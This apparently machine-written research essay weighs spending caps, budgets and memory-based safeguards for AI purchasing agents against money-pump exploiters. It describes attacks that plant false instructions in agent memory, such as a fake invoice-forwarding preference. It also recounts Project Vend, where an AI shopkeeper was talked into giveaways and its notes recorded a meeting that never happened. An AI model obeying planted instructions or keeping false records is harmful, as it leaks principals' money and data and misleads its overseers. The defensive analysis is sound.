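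## What the limits cost in legitimate activity

The right limit depends on the legitimate activity it blocks as well as the losses it prevents. A principal may prefer to set every limit as low as possible, since few people will dispute a $1 charge. A daily budget of $1 would cut the loss in the running example from $2,880 a day to $1, but it would also stop the agent from buying lunch.

### Five costs

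| Cost | Usual cause | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Honest payment refused | Per-transaction cap | A plumber's bill is $180 and the cap is $150 |
| Work stalled | Cumulative budget | The agent books a flight, and the budget runs out before it can book the hotel |
| Reversal forbidden | One-way rule | The agent moves a shop to a larger web-hosting plan for December and can't move it back in January |
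| New seller excluded | Allowlist | The only approved ink supplier has run out, and the agent can't try another |
| Delay | Approval by a person | The last two train seats sell at 2 a.m. while the principal is asleep |

When a limit blocks a legitimate purchase, the principal loses whatever the purchase was worth above its price. The loss can be larger if the refusal stalls a task partway through. For example, an agent may have already bought a nonrefundable flight that is useless without the hotel it can't book. The loss from excluding new sellers is the hardest to notice, because an agent that searches only approved shops never tries to pay any others, so these missed purchases don't appear in the log of refusals.

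Wrongful refusals often come from a mismatch between the principal's instructions and the information the control uses. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* reports 22 runs with false alarms. In 15 of them, the user had named the recipient only in ordinary text, which the allowlist doesn't use. The other seven resulted from ambiguous policies. In one, a customer moved five airline reservations from business class to economy, and the rules didn't specify whether bags already on the booking would now cost extra. Budgets also cause wrongful refusals, as in Ghosh's test, where ordinary fees used up the session budget.

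Work can stall even when a budget is large enough on average. In Mohammadi and Bindschaedler's simulation, most of the orders in a burst had to wait. An early warning would help, but agents are poor at giving one. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested five leading agents in four environments and found them consistently too optimistic. The agents kept spending on tasks that were unlikely to succeed instead of alerting the user.

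Researchers have measured delay least of all. *Bounded Agents* (2026) compares a strict setting, which denies every action that needs approval, with one that simulates a person's approval. That comparison can show how many tasks fail without approval but succeed with it, but not how long a real person would take to answer.

### Commitment against flexibility

Economists have studied the same trade-off in people who limit themselves. *Commitment vs. Flexibility* (Amador, Werning and Angeletos, 2006) considers a person who knows they will be tempted to overspend but can't foresee what they will need. The person should keep every option open if there is no temptation, and commit to one exact amount if there is no uncertainty. When they face both, they have to decide in advance which options to remove.

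The person divides a fixed sum between spending now, c, and saving, k. Before the choice, they learn how much they need to spend, θ, which nobody else can observe. They judge the outcome differently in advance and in the moment:

in advance: θU(c) + W(k)

in the moment: θU(c) + βW(k)

U and W measure the satisfaction from spending and saving. The number β is at most 1, and a smaller β means a stronger temptation.

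Suppose the person has $200 a week, U and W are both logarithms, and β is 0.8. In advance, they would want to spend 200 × θ/(1 + θ), but in the moment they spend 200 × θ/(0.8 + θ). If θ is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0.5 and 1.5, the amount they would want to spend ranges from $67 to $120, and the amount they actually spend ranges from $77 to $130.

Amador and colleagues show that the best set of options always gives everyone above some level of need, θₚ, the same amount. At the highest needs, the tempted person wants to spend more than they would have approved in advance for any need at all, so flexibility there has no value. Unless the temptation is so strong that every case gets the same amount, the threshold satisfies

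θₚ ÷ β = average need among the cases at or above θₚ

The cap is therefore the amount the person would have chosen in advance for the average case in which it binds. In the example, θₚ is 1 and the cap is $111, which binds half the time. With a weaker temptation (β = 0.9), the cap rises to $115 and binds 27% of the time. With β = 0.5, the best rule is a fixed $100 a week, whatever the need.

### When a simple cap is the best rule

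A cap may be only part of the best rule. For a simple cap to be enough, the following quantity must not fall as θ rises towards the threshold:

F(θ) + (1 − β) × θ × f(θ)

F(θ) is the share of cases with a need of at most θ, and f(θ) is the density, which measures how common needs near θ are. The condition holds if all needs are equally common, as in the example, and for almost any pattern of needs if the temptation is weak enough. Amador and colleagues prove that a simple cap is best if and only if the condition holds.

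It can fail when needs fall into separate groups. Suppose the person usually needs about $70, occasionally needs about $105, and rarely needs anything in between. The density then drops steeply just above the common level. The person may do better under a rule with a gap, such as one that allows anything up to $80 or from $100 to $111, but nothing in between. The gap moves some people who would have spent $85 down to $80, which corrects their overspending, and moves others up to $100, which makes it worse. When the density falls steeply, more people move down than up.

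The best rule can also involve what economists call money burning, where the person may spend more only if they also throw some money away. This discourages them from claiming a need they don't have. Amador and colleagues originally concluded that money burning was unnecessary when only two levels of need are possible, or at the top of a continuous range. Ambrus and Egorov, in *Comment on “Commitment vs. Flexibility”*, showed that it can be optimal in both cases. For an agent, the equivalent might be a fee on large purchases.

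### How much of the theory applies to an agent

Amador and colleagues treat a person's earlier self as a principal and the tempted self as an agent, and apply the same mathematics to citizens who limit a government that likes spending more than they do. Several of their assumptions also fit a principal with an AI agent. The agent learns about needs and prices that the principal can't check at the time. Where the principal can check them, a rule based on those facts, such as a price list, works better than a cap. The model also excludes bonuses and fines, which would be pointless for most software.

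The assumption about temptation fits AI agents less well. In the model, the person spends somewhat too much on something they value, which resembles a shopping agent that pays 13% extra for a product with a best-seller claim. But an exploited agent can spend the whole budget and get nothing for it, on a day when the principal needed very little. Amador and colleagues extend the model to temptation that varies at random, though in that version, too, no exploiter chooses how strong the temptation is.

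Needs also have to follow a known pattern. An earlier version of the model covers many periods, provided the need in one period doesn't affect the need in the next. Halac and Yared drop that condition and study governments whose shocks persist. An agent that restocks a shop in December is similar, since a busy Monday makes a busy Tuesday more likely.

The theory therefore gives good reason to cap an agent that habitually overspends. Protection against an attack that takes everything needs a different calculation.

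### A rule for sizing the cap

Let B be the budget for one period and D the honest demand, meaning what the agent would spend on legitimate purchases if nothing stopped it. Let q be the chance of an attack that takes the whole budget, and g the value that the principal loses for each honest dollar refused. The expected cost of the budget is

cost = g × E[max(D − B, 0)] + q × B

The first term is the average honest spending above the budget, multiplied by the cost of each refused dollar. The second is the expected loss to an attacker.

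Raising the budget by $1 adds q to the expected loss, because an attacker would take that dollar too. It also saves g whenever honest demand exceeds the budget. The cost is lowest where the two are equal:

P(D > B) = q ÷ g

With q at 1% and g at 20 cents, the principal should set the budget at the 95th percentile of honest demand, so that it falls short in 5% of periods. An attack also crowds out that period's honest purchases, but counting that loss only raises the 5% to 5.05%.

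How often the budget should fall short depends heavily on g, which differs between purchases. If a refused purchase can wait until tomorrow, g might be 2 cents, and the budget should fall short in half of all periods. If the agent needs $3 of data to finish a report worth $63, refusing the purchase loses $60, or $20 for each refused dollar, and the budget should fall short in only 0.05% of periods. A principal with both kinds of purchase would do better with a separate budget for each. If g is no higher than q, the budget should be zero.

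### Bursts and unknown risks

When demand is steady, the principal doesn't need to know q very precisely. The table compares two patterns of honest demand that both average $50 a day, with g at 20 cents. Steady demand is normally distributed with a standard deviation of $10. Uneven demand is never below $25 and exceeds any larger amount B with probability (25/B)².

| Daily chance of attack | Days when the budget falls short | Best budget, steady demand | Best budget, uneven demand |
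|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.5% | $76 | $354 |
| 1% | 5% | $66 | $112 |
| 5% | 25% | $57 | $50 |
| 10% | 50% | $50 | $35 |

Across this range, the best budget for steady demand falls by about a third, while the best budget for uneven demand falls by 90%.

When an agent's spending comes in bursts, a small change in the chance of attack can greatly change the best budget. Suppose the agent needs $20 on nine days out of ten and $320 on the tenth. With a 1% chance of attack, a $320 budget is better, with an expected cost of $3.20 a day compared with $6.20 for a $20 budget. Once the chance of attack passes 2%, the best budget drops straight from $320 to $20. If the principal knows which day will be expensive, they can raise the budget for that day only, and the expected cost falls to 50 cents a day at the 1% chance of attack. An attacker who also knows the day would reduce that saving.

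A stateless agent makes q larger than the number of separate attacks suggests, because a trick that works today will probably work tomorrow. Suppose attacks start after 1,000 quiet days on average, and each goes unnoticed for 30 days. The exploiter then takes the budget on 2.9% of days, and with uneven demand the best budget is about $66. If an alert led someone to end each attack within a day, the share of days would fall to 0.1% and the best budget would rise to $354, so fast detection allows more legitimate purchases as well as reducing theft.

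A larger budget may also attract more attackers. If the chance of attack rises in proportion to the budget, each extra dollar increases both the amount at risk and the chance of losing it. The rule then becomes P(D > B) = 2q ÷ g, which lowers the budget in the original example from the 95th percentile of D to the 90th.

The principal needs records of what the agent tried to buy as well as what it bought, because payments made under an old cap understate demand. The records also have to exclude exploitative sales. Otherwise, an exploiter who makes small sales for months can raise the measured percentile, which raises the next budget.

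Percentiles can also mislead when tasks differ. Nabi, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?*, planned to use percentiles to limit how many tokens a coding agent could process. On seven of eleven trial tasks in one benchmark, the middle limit was too small for even the first call to the model. They switched to limits of one, two and four times the number of tokens used in a typical attempt. A principal should check that a budget covers the smallest useful purchase for each kind of task.

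### Evidence from human buyers

Public procurement offers a partial analogy, since governments also limit what their buyers can spend without permission. Bandiera, Best, Khan and Prat (2021), in *The Allocation of Authority in Organizations*, ran a field experiment with 600 procurement officers in Punjab, Pakistan. The officers bought everyday supplies for public offices and usually needed an auditor to approve a purchase before payment. One group could spend more cash without prior approval, and the auditor could demand fewer documents from it. A second group received performance pay, a third had both changes, and a fourth had neither.

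Extra autonomy alone reduced prices by 9% without reducing quality. The effect was stronger where the auditor tended to delay approvals until the end of the financial year. Performance pay had little effect unless the auditor approved purchases without delay. A 9% saving on $1,000 of daily purchases is $90, nearly the full loss that a $100 daily budget allows in the running example.

The result is a better argument against slow approvals than against automatic caps, because a policy engine processes payments immediately and has no incentive to delay them. Autonomy was also safer for the officers than it would be for a stateless agent, since they could remember which suppliers had overcharged them and no exploiter could send them thousands of offers a day. An agent given the same freedom might lose far more than 9%.

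Human buyers also adjust their purchases to avoid limits. Palguta and Pertold (2017), in *Manipulation of Procurement Contracts*, studied Czech rules that let officials choose which firms could bid on contracts below certain values. Contracts clustered just below those values, and these contracts were more likely to go to firms with anonymous owners. An agent that doesn't know its cap can't aim just below it, but a seller can find the cap by trial and error and then charge $49 under a $50 limit. Clustering is also a useful warning sign, since honest prices are unlikely to cluster just below a principal's private limit.

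### Task success under limits

Few studies measure how much a limit hinders an honest principal. A clean test would give agents the same honest purchases with and without a spending cap, but most published tests don't make this comparison. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) notes that the field has no agreed criteria, and recommends measuring false denials and the burden on users as well as attacks prevented. The APort Vault test included no harmless requests. Uddin and colleagues report that the share of successful requests fell from 66.7% to 52.8% when they turned on their two spending rules, but those figures combine honest requests with attacks.

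Nabi and colleagues come closest to measuring how much legitimate work a spending cap prevents, although they limited tokens rather than money. Their agent repaired faulty programs and, after each attempt, was told only how many hidden tests the program had passed. They ran 136 tasks four times under each condition. The agent solved the task in 73.5% of runs without a cap and in 53.5% with a cap that allowed about two attempts. The tokens used per solved task fell from 13,720 to 1,179 with the cap.

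Most of the saving came from runs that were making no progress. Without the cap, a quarter of runs continued until they reached a hidden ceiling of 40,000 tokens, and these runs used most of the tokens. The cap saved about 9,460 tokens per run but prevented one repair in every five runs, so it saved about 47,000 tokens for each repair lost. At $10 per million tokens, that is 47 cents. A principal who values a repair at more than that should raise the cap.

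A looser cap blocks less legitimate work. On a smaller set of tasks, the agent solved 63.0% of runs when capped at one attempt's worth of tokens, 70.8% at two and 82.4% at four. A weaker model solved 11.1% of runs without a cap and none under any cap. Both models had downloadable weights and were far from the strongest available, so the loss may be larger or smaller for better agents.

Other results also suggest that a moderate limit can prevent very little legitimate work. In *The Default Trap* (2026), a Gemini agent without a plan completed 7.7% of airline customer-service tasks within ten responses, 30.8% within 20, and no more within 60. These figures come from cutting off the same runs at different points, so they don't show how the agent would behave under a real limit.

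In *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) let a web-search agent based on Gemini 2.5 Pro make up to 10, 30 or 100 calls to each of two tools. As the limit increased, accuracy on a set of hard questions rose only from 10.3% to 10.5% and then 12.6%, while the cost per question rose from 5.2 to 9.9 cents. A cap of 50 calls would have been too low for only 0.8% of the questions.

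With the limit of ten calls, the agent scored 12.8% when it could see how many calls it had left and was given advice on using them. Nabi and colleagues found no such benefit with a token limit. Their agent did no better when told the limit than when given an unrelated sentence of similar length. One possible reason is that an agent can count its remaining calls but can't easily predict how many tokens it will use. Telling an agent about a limit may therefore reduce the loss in performance under some limits but not others.

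Raising a limit helps only if the agent uses the extra money well. *EcoAgent-Bench* (Wu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 304 tasks with priced actions, from a cheap local search to an expensive research tool. Agents that called these tools directly gave a correct answer within budget on only 3.9% to 24.0% of tasks. GPT-5.4 never used the expensive tool when the budget was too small for it, and only 3% of the time when the budget was large enough. Two other models, by contrast, exceeded the budget on most questions that a cheap search could answer.

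Newer models handle real money better. In *Agent Money Benchmark*, Chen, Hsieh and Fu (2026) had 12 models buy data with USDC under stated budgets. On the 27 tasks that mainly tested budgeting, 304 of 324 runs succeeded, and seven models completed every task. This shows that good agents can work within a limit, but the benchmark has no version without budgets, so it doesn't show how much the limit reduces what they can do. Chen and colleagues run the service through which they tested the models.

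A tight budget can help a dishonest seller. In one example, two agents had each spent $0.012 of a $0.024 budget when a seller demanded a second payment for a document they had already bought. Claude Sonnet 5.5 paid another $0.001 and failed the task. Claude Opus 5.5 refused, bought the document from a different seller for $0.010 and passed. With a budget of $0.020, Opus couldn't have afforded to buy from the other seller.

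The way a control refuses a request also affects how much work gets done. *Budget-Constrained Agentic Large Language Models* (Liu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of enforcing the same budget on 765 tasks. All kept GPT-4.1 mini within budget, but its success rate ranged from 44.9% to 63.8%. The best method estimated the cost of the remaining steps before allowing each purchase. It divided the price of each step by its chance of working, so a $5 search that works half the time counted as $10. If the plan looked too expensive, the method blocked the purchase and showed the agent which steps would break the budget. An agent planning a trip could learn that the hotel was unaffordable before it bought the flight.

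A refusal doesn't always end the task. In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026), a policy engine denied at least one call in 68 of 600 airline trials and 131 of 1,368 retail trials. The agent still completed the task in 76.5% of the airline trials with denials and 82.4% of the retail ones. Many of the denials were for skipped steps, such as failing to ask the customer for confirmation, which an agent can correct. An agent that has run out of money has no similar remedy, but some keep requesting payments anyway. At the APort Vault level that allowed no payments, Uchibeke found that models that requested a transfer made nearly two requests per evaluation on average.

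## What memory does better and worse

In the running example, a $100 daily budget still lets the exploiter take $100 every day, because the budget's ledger records only how much the agent has spent. An agent that remembered its own trades could notice that someone was selling it item A for the second time, so it would lose a few dollars once and nothing after that.

Memory-based safeguards usually take one of these forms:

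- A trade log lists what the agent gave up, received and paid in each past trade.
- A partner record stores how each counterparty has behaved, for example that a seller charged $147 for $130 headphones.
- A history-dependent rule tells the agent to refuse certain offers because of what it chose or turned down before. The agent needs a log to follow it.

### Thornley's rule

The philosopher Elliott Thornley has proposed a history-dependent rule for agents with incomplete preferences, under which an agent never chooses an option if it has already turned down one that it strictly prefers. An agent has incomplete preferences if, for example, it has a preferential gap between a laptop and a camera, meaning that it prefers neither to the other and a $1 discount on the laptop doesn't change that. If it were indifferent between them, the discount would make it prefer the laptop.

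A trader can exploit the gap. The agent swaps its laptop for the camera, then swaps the camera and $1 for the same laptop. Neither swap goes against its preferences, but it ends up with the laptop it started with and $1 less. Under Thornley's rule, the agent refuses the second swap because it has already given up the chance to keep both the laptop and the $1. It keeps the camera, which it likes no less than the laptop minus $1.

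The rule never makes such an agent act against a preference if its strict preferences are transitive and it can always keep what it holds. Suppose the agent holds H, and the rule makes it refuse an offer O that it prefers to H for the first time. Then the agent must have turned down some X that it prefers to O and therefore, by transitivity, to H. It can't have taken H instead of X, because that would go against its preference, and it can't have taken H later, because the rule would have forbidden it. So it must have refused X while holding H, which means that refusing O wasn't the first such refusal. If the agent can't always keep what it holds, it also has to know the coming offers and reason backwards from them.

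*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* develops a formal version called Dynamic Strong Maximality. The agent picks a plan that is acceptable to it now and that no other currently acceptable plan strictly beat at an earlier point. The proofs treat forced money pumps, in which the agent's preferences compel every step, separately from unforced ones, in which they only permit it. Even a myopic agent escapes forced pumps if it knows what each option yields and its preferences are Suzumura consistent, meaning that no cycle of preferences and indifferences contains a strict preference. A stateless agent that meets these conditions therefore has the same protection. To escape an unforced pump, such as the one with the laptop and the camera, a myopic agent needs a record of what it gave up.

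### Why cyclic preferences need a different rule

The agent in the running example prefers C to A, B to C, and A to B, so it isn't Suzumura consistent. In the first session it gives up A and pays $1 for C. In the second it can pay $1 to swap C for B. Thornley's rule forbids this because the agent has already given up A, which it prefers to B, so the agent has to refuse B even though it prefers B to C.

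Worse, B is now among the options the agent has turned down, and it prefers B to C. When someone offers B again, the rule forbids taking B because of A and keeping C because of B, so the agent has no permitted choice. *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* (Bradley, 2015) proves the related result that Strong Maximality, the choice rule behind the formal version above, always leaves at least one permitted option if and only if the agent's preferences are Suzumura consistent.

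An agent with cyclic preferences can instead refuse any trade that would give it back an item it held before and leave it with less money than it had then. This rule prevents the agent from completing a money pump and always lets it keep its current item. The agent must act against a preference to follow the rule, since when it holds B it would rather pay $1 for A. That makes the rule a form of resolute choice, which Gustafsson considers irrational, but a principal will hardly object to a rule that stops the agent from losing money.

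### The running example with memory

Suppose every session can read an accurate trade log, and the agent follows the rule against completing a pump.

| Session | Agent holds | Paid so far | Offer | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | $0 | C for $1 | Accepts |
| 2 | C | $1 | B for $1 | Accepts |
| 3 | B | $2 | A for $1 | Refuses, because it held A before paying anything |
| 4 | B | $2 | A new item, D, for $1 | Accepts |

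The exploiter gets $2 from the cycle, or $3 if the agent notices the repetition only after it has A back. The loss never grows beyond that, whereas a $100 daily budget allows a loss of $3,000 in 30 days. The agent can still make any number of honest swaps like the one in session 4.

Memory also helps when there is no cycle. An agent that remembers paying $130 for headphones can refuse to pay $147. It may recognize "A, new edition" as the item it gave up last week, which a policy engine that compares product codes would miss.

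All of this assumes that the copies share the log, the log is accurate, the partner keeps the same identity and the model uses what it reads.

### Copies with separate logs

If each copy of the agent keeps its own log, the exploiter can take $2 from each, including every new copy that starts with an empty log. The one-way rule has the same weakness.

Sharing the log helps, but there may be a delay. If the software saves a session only when it ends, 20 copies can each buy $147 headphones from the same seller before any of them can read about the other purchases. The principal then loses $340 before the partner record contains a complaint.

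### False and planted memories

An agent without memory forgets false claims as well as facts. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an email that falsely claims a user wants outgoing invoices forwarded to a certain address. An agent without memory might leak one invoice, while one with memory might save the claim as a preference and leak every later invoice too.

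Yang and colleagues tested this with five memory systems and an agent running on GPT-5.6 Luna. The agent worked through series of office, travel, banking and messaging tasks, with each task in a new session. The researchers planted one instruction in something the agent read during the first session and didn't intervene again. Depending on the memory system, the agent followed the instruction in 8% to 21% of the later tasks. After a second model had refined the planted text for each system, the range was 9% to 46%.

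A memory full of ordinary material offered some protection. When it already held about 50 harmless conversations and the tasks ranged across all four areas, the agent followed planted instructions in at most 5% of later tasks. But with one memory system, the agent still did so at least once in 45% of the series, and once may be enough if the instruction concerns a large payment.

Deleting a planted memory may not solve the problem, because an agent that acted on it may have saved an account of what it did, which later sessions can retrieve. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) describes the same process with ordinary mistakes. An error in a stored lesson affects the agent's next actions, and the agent then derives a new lesson from those actions. In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025), a driving agent's performance fell rapidly within 500 runs after researchers added noise to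 its initial memory. Zhang and colleagues warn that false "learned experiences" can shift a trading agent's behavior so gradually that the change is hard to detect.

A designer can't easily avoid the risk by choosing a better memory system. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) found that saving and retrieving memories aggressively improves performance on long tasks but also gives attackers more opportunities.

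Checking memories before use helps considerably. *ExpGuard* (2026) presents a system that checks each remembered experience, and repairs it if necessary, before the agent sees it. In one test, it cut the success rate of attacks from 53.8% to 10.9% and raised the share of tasks completed from 33.1% to 69.5%. In another, 26.5% of attacks still succeeded. A lower success rate doesn't cap the loss, because an attacker can keep trying.

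Even a true record can mislead the agent. In *The Envelope Layer*, Han (2026) sent agents harmful requests from another agent and varied the outcomes of earlier tasks recorded in their memories. Memories of success made the agents more likely to comply, and memories of failure made them less likely. Mixed memories mostly brought compliance back to the level of agents with no memory. This matters in the running example because every swap gives the agent an item it prefers. An agent that grades its own trades might record all three swaps as successes and become more willing to repeat them. The log should therefore record items and balances rather than the agent's judgments of its trades.

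### Partners who change their names

A partner record fails if the exploiter can return under another name. If the agent's only safeguard is to block any partner who has sold it a full cycle of swaps, the exploiter can take $3 under each name and needs 960 names to collect a full day's $2,880. If opening an account costs $5, the exploiter loses money on each cycle but can still profit by overcharging the agent by $17 for headphones.

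The agent also has to know who sent a message. Han notes that in A2A, a standard for messages between agents, the sender's identity travels in a separate header and isn't cryptographically bound to the message. A log that tracks items avoids this problem for trading cycles, because the agent can recognize an item no matter who is selling it.

### Records the model misreads

A complete and accurate log is useful only if the model can work out what follows from it. In *Agent Memory as Rate-Limited Filtering*, Guo and Guo (2026) gave models logs of permissions granted, withdrawn or reinstated, and asked whether a service was now allowed to act. An agent that checks whether it has held an item before faces a similar task.

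One model with 14 billion parameters scored 83% after eight events and 48% after 256, where guessing would score 50%. A reasoning model with 120 billion parameters scored 95% at 256 events but 87% at 1,024, while using code to build the current state from the parsed events gave 99%. An agent that makes 120 trades an hour would log 256 trades in just over two hours and 1,024 in about eight and a half. The strongest current models can probably handle longer logs than these, but the results suggest that length eventually becomes a problem.

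Letting the model maintain a shorter record didn't help. Guo and Guo had the 14-billion-parameter model rewrite a ledger of current permissions every 16 events. After 256 events, its answers were still no better than guesses. Only 8 of 80 ledgers still included the permission in question, although they had room for it. The same model interpreted 35,743 of 35,744 log lines correctly when it saw them one at a time. When models only interpreted the lines and code applied the updates, accuracy after 256 events was 80% to 89%.

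Code can do the same for trades. To apply the rule against completing a pump, it needs one entry per item, showing how much the agent had paid in total when it last held that item.

### Project Vend

An agent can also notice a mistake and then repeat it. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes a small shop that Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran for about a month in 2025 in the company's San Francisco office. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, could keep notes, because the shop's full history was too long for the model to read at once. Employees talked it into issuing discount codes, and it gave away some goods, including a tungsten cube. When an employee asked why it offered a 25% staff discount although 99% of its customers were staff, Claudius called this an excellent point and announced a plan to eliminate discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

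The agent's notes weren't reliable either. After a confused episode in which it claimed to be a person in a blue blazer, its notes described a meeting with Anthropic's security team that had never taken place, a false memory that nobody had planted.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase with newer models, in which Claudius gained a customer database and an inventory system that always showed what each item had cost. Its instructions also required it to check prices and delivery times before answering a request for a new product. Anthropic considers such procedures among the most effective changes and compares them to "institutional memory". They suit a stateless agent well because they are present in every session, even though the agent doesn't remember the mistakes that led to them.

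A second agent, which acted as Claudius's manager, was less useful. The number of discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. But refunds tripled, store credits doubled, and the manager approved lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused it. Both agents ran on the same model and shared many of its weaknesses.

Weeks with a loss largely disappeared in the second phase, but it's impossible to tell how much of the improvement came from better records. Anthropic also changed the models, tools and instructions, and employees grew tired of asking for deals. Claudius also had an outside limit throughout this phase, since it couldn't buy anything without going through a person.

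### What it costs to keep the history

Remembering costs money even when the record is accurate. Each time an agent calls its model, the provider charges for the text it sends, including any old results from tools. If the first call contains P tokens and each tool result adds T, then N calls process

N × P + N(N − 1)/2 × T

tokens in total. With P = 1,000, T = 500 and N = 20, that is 115,000 tokens, of which 95,000 are old results. A dishonest tool can run up the bill by returning long but plausible answers.

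In *Persistent Billable State*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) used two model providers to compare keeping old results in full, deleting them, and replacing them with short summaries written by code. On tasks where each result repeated the important facts, keeping everything cost 21% to 36% more than the alternatives. On 12 tasks that required earlier results, agents with summaries succeeded 10 times with one provider and 11 with the other, while agents whose old results were deleted succeeded only twice with each. Keeping everything gave at least 10 successes, so the summaries preserved nearly all the benefit at a lower cost. The experiment tested memory within a session, and the value of remembering earlier sessions may differ.

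Defenses against planted memories add a further burden. *The Price of Safety* (2026) points out that they process all of an agent's traffic, although little of it is hostile. It also found that the accuracy of an agent's answers doesn't show how often a defense withholds a memory.

### A direct comparison

No published experiment seems to have tested the same exploiter against a spending cap and against an agent's memory. Han's study comes closest, but it compares remembered outcomes with fixed labels that only warn the model not to trust a message, rather than with a policy engine that can refuse a payment. When messages had no forged source, strong labels cut the rate at which agents complied with harmful requests by 56 to 61 percentage points. Memories had a larger effect than any change to the labels.

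A proper test would need at least four groups of agents: one with no safeguard, one with a shared $100 daily budget, one with a trade log and partner record, and one with both. In a fifth group, a policy engine could enforce the rule against completing a pump. Comparing this group with the agents that read their own log would show how much protection agents lose when they misread or ignore the log.

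The exploiter should have its own memory. In *Adaptive Adversaries* (2026), attackers that could see their earlier attempts and the replies won 13 of 36 contests, while attackers without that history won none. The attackers with history also received feedback from the scorer, so memory may not explain the whole difference. The exploiter should get equal practice against each group and be free to run cycles, overcharge, change names and plant false memories.

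Each trial could simulate 30 days with 20 copies of the agent and mix the exploiter's offers with honest ones, including returns, repeat purchases and new sellers. The researchers should report the average loss, the largest loss, the value of honest trades blocked and the cost of running the model. They should count whole trials, as Uchibeke counted sessions. If 300 trials produced no loss above a given size, the upper bound on the rate of trials with such a loss would be about 1%.

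Until someone runs such a test, the running example gives the clearest comparison. In the table, each safeguard is assumed to work as intended and to be the only one in place.

| Safeguard | Remaining loss | Honest act it blocks | What it must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 per-transaction cap | $2,880 a day | Any purchase over $5 | The amount in the payment request |
| $100 daily budget | $100 a day | Purchases after the money runs out | A ledger that covers every copy |
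| Rate limit, burst of 10 and 10 more an hour | $250 on the first day, then $240 a day | Many small purchases in a busy hour | A count that covers every copy |
| Allowlist | Nothing if the exploiter is off it, $2,880 a day otherwise | Buying from a new seller | Whoever compiles the list |
| One-way rule | $2 for each A the agent starts with | Returning or reversing a purchase | The identity of the goods |
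| Price list with every item at $50 | Nothing | Paying more than the listed price for a good reason | The listed prices |
| Trade log and the rule against completing a pump | $2 in total | Buying back an item at a loss because needs have changed | The log, and the model's use of it |
| Partner record that blocks after one cycle | $3 for each name | Dealing again with a seller who made an honest mistake | The partner's identity, and the agent's judgment of the trade |

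### A hard budget around an agent that remembers

Suppose the agent has both a trade log and a shared $100 daily budget. While the log works, the exploiter gets $2. On day 11, someone plants a false memory that makes the agent accept every swap again. The budget limits the exploiter to $2,000 over the remaining 20 days of the month, compared with $57,600 without it.

A good memory can also justify a larger budget. Under the sizing rule P(D > B) = q ÷ g, cutting the daily chance of a successful attack from 5% to 1% raises the best budget for uneven demand from $50 to $112, so the agent can make more honest purchases. But the principal has to count every day that a planted memory remains active, and one false entry may last for weeks.

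The agent may refuse an offer because of something it remembers, but a memory must never loosen the budget or any other limit. The agent can then waste at most its existing budget because of a false memory. A false memory can still keep it from trading with a reliable seller, for example if a competitor convinces it that the seller cheats customers.

The agent can check its notes against the payment system's ledger. If the notes give $147 as the usual price of headphones and the ledger lists three payments of $130, the agent should go by the ledger. The notes are still useful for what the ledger doesn't record, such as whether the headphones broke. If the policy engine can identify the goods, it can also enforce the rule against completing a pump, so the protection no longer depends on the model reading the log correctly.

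A budget can also increase as the agent makes verified progress. Zhang, Xia and colleagues gave an agent 24 tasks with a fixed cap of 10 cents each, and it completed 13. When the software raised the cap to 13 and then 16 cents after verifying progress, the agent completed 22, and the average cost rose only from 9.9 to 11.3 cents. Claims of progress by the model or its tools didn't count. The comparison used one small model, and nobody tried to exploit it. A principal could do the same in shopping by releasing more money after a confirmed delivery. A seller who delivers overpriced headphones would pass that check, so the highest cap still has to be an amount the principal can afford to lose.
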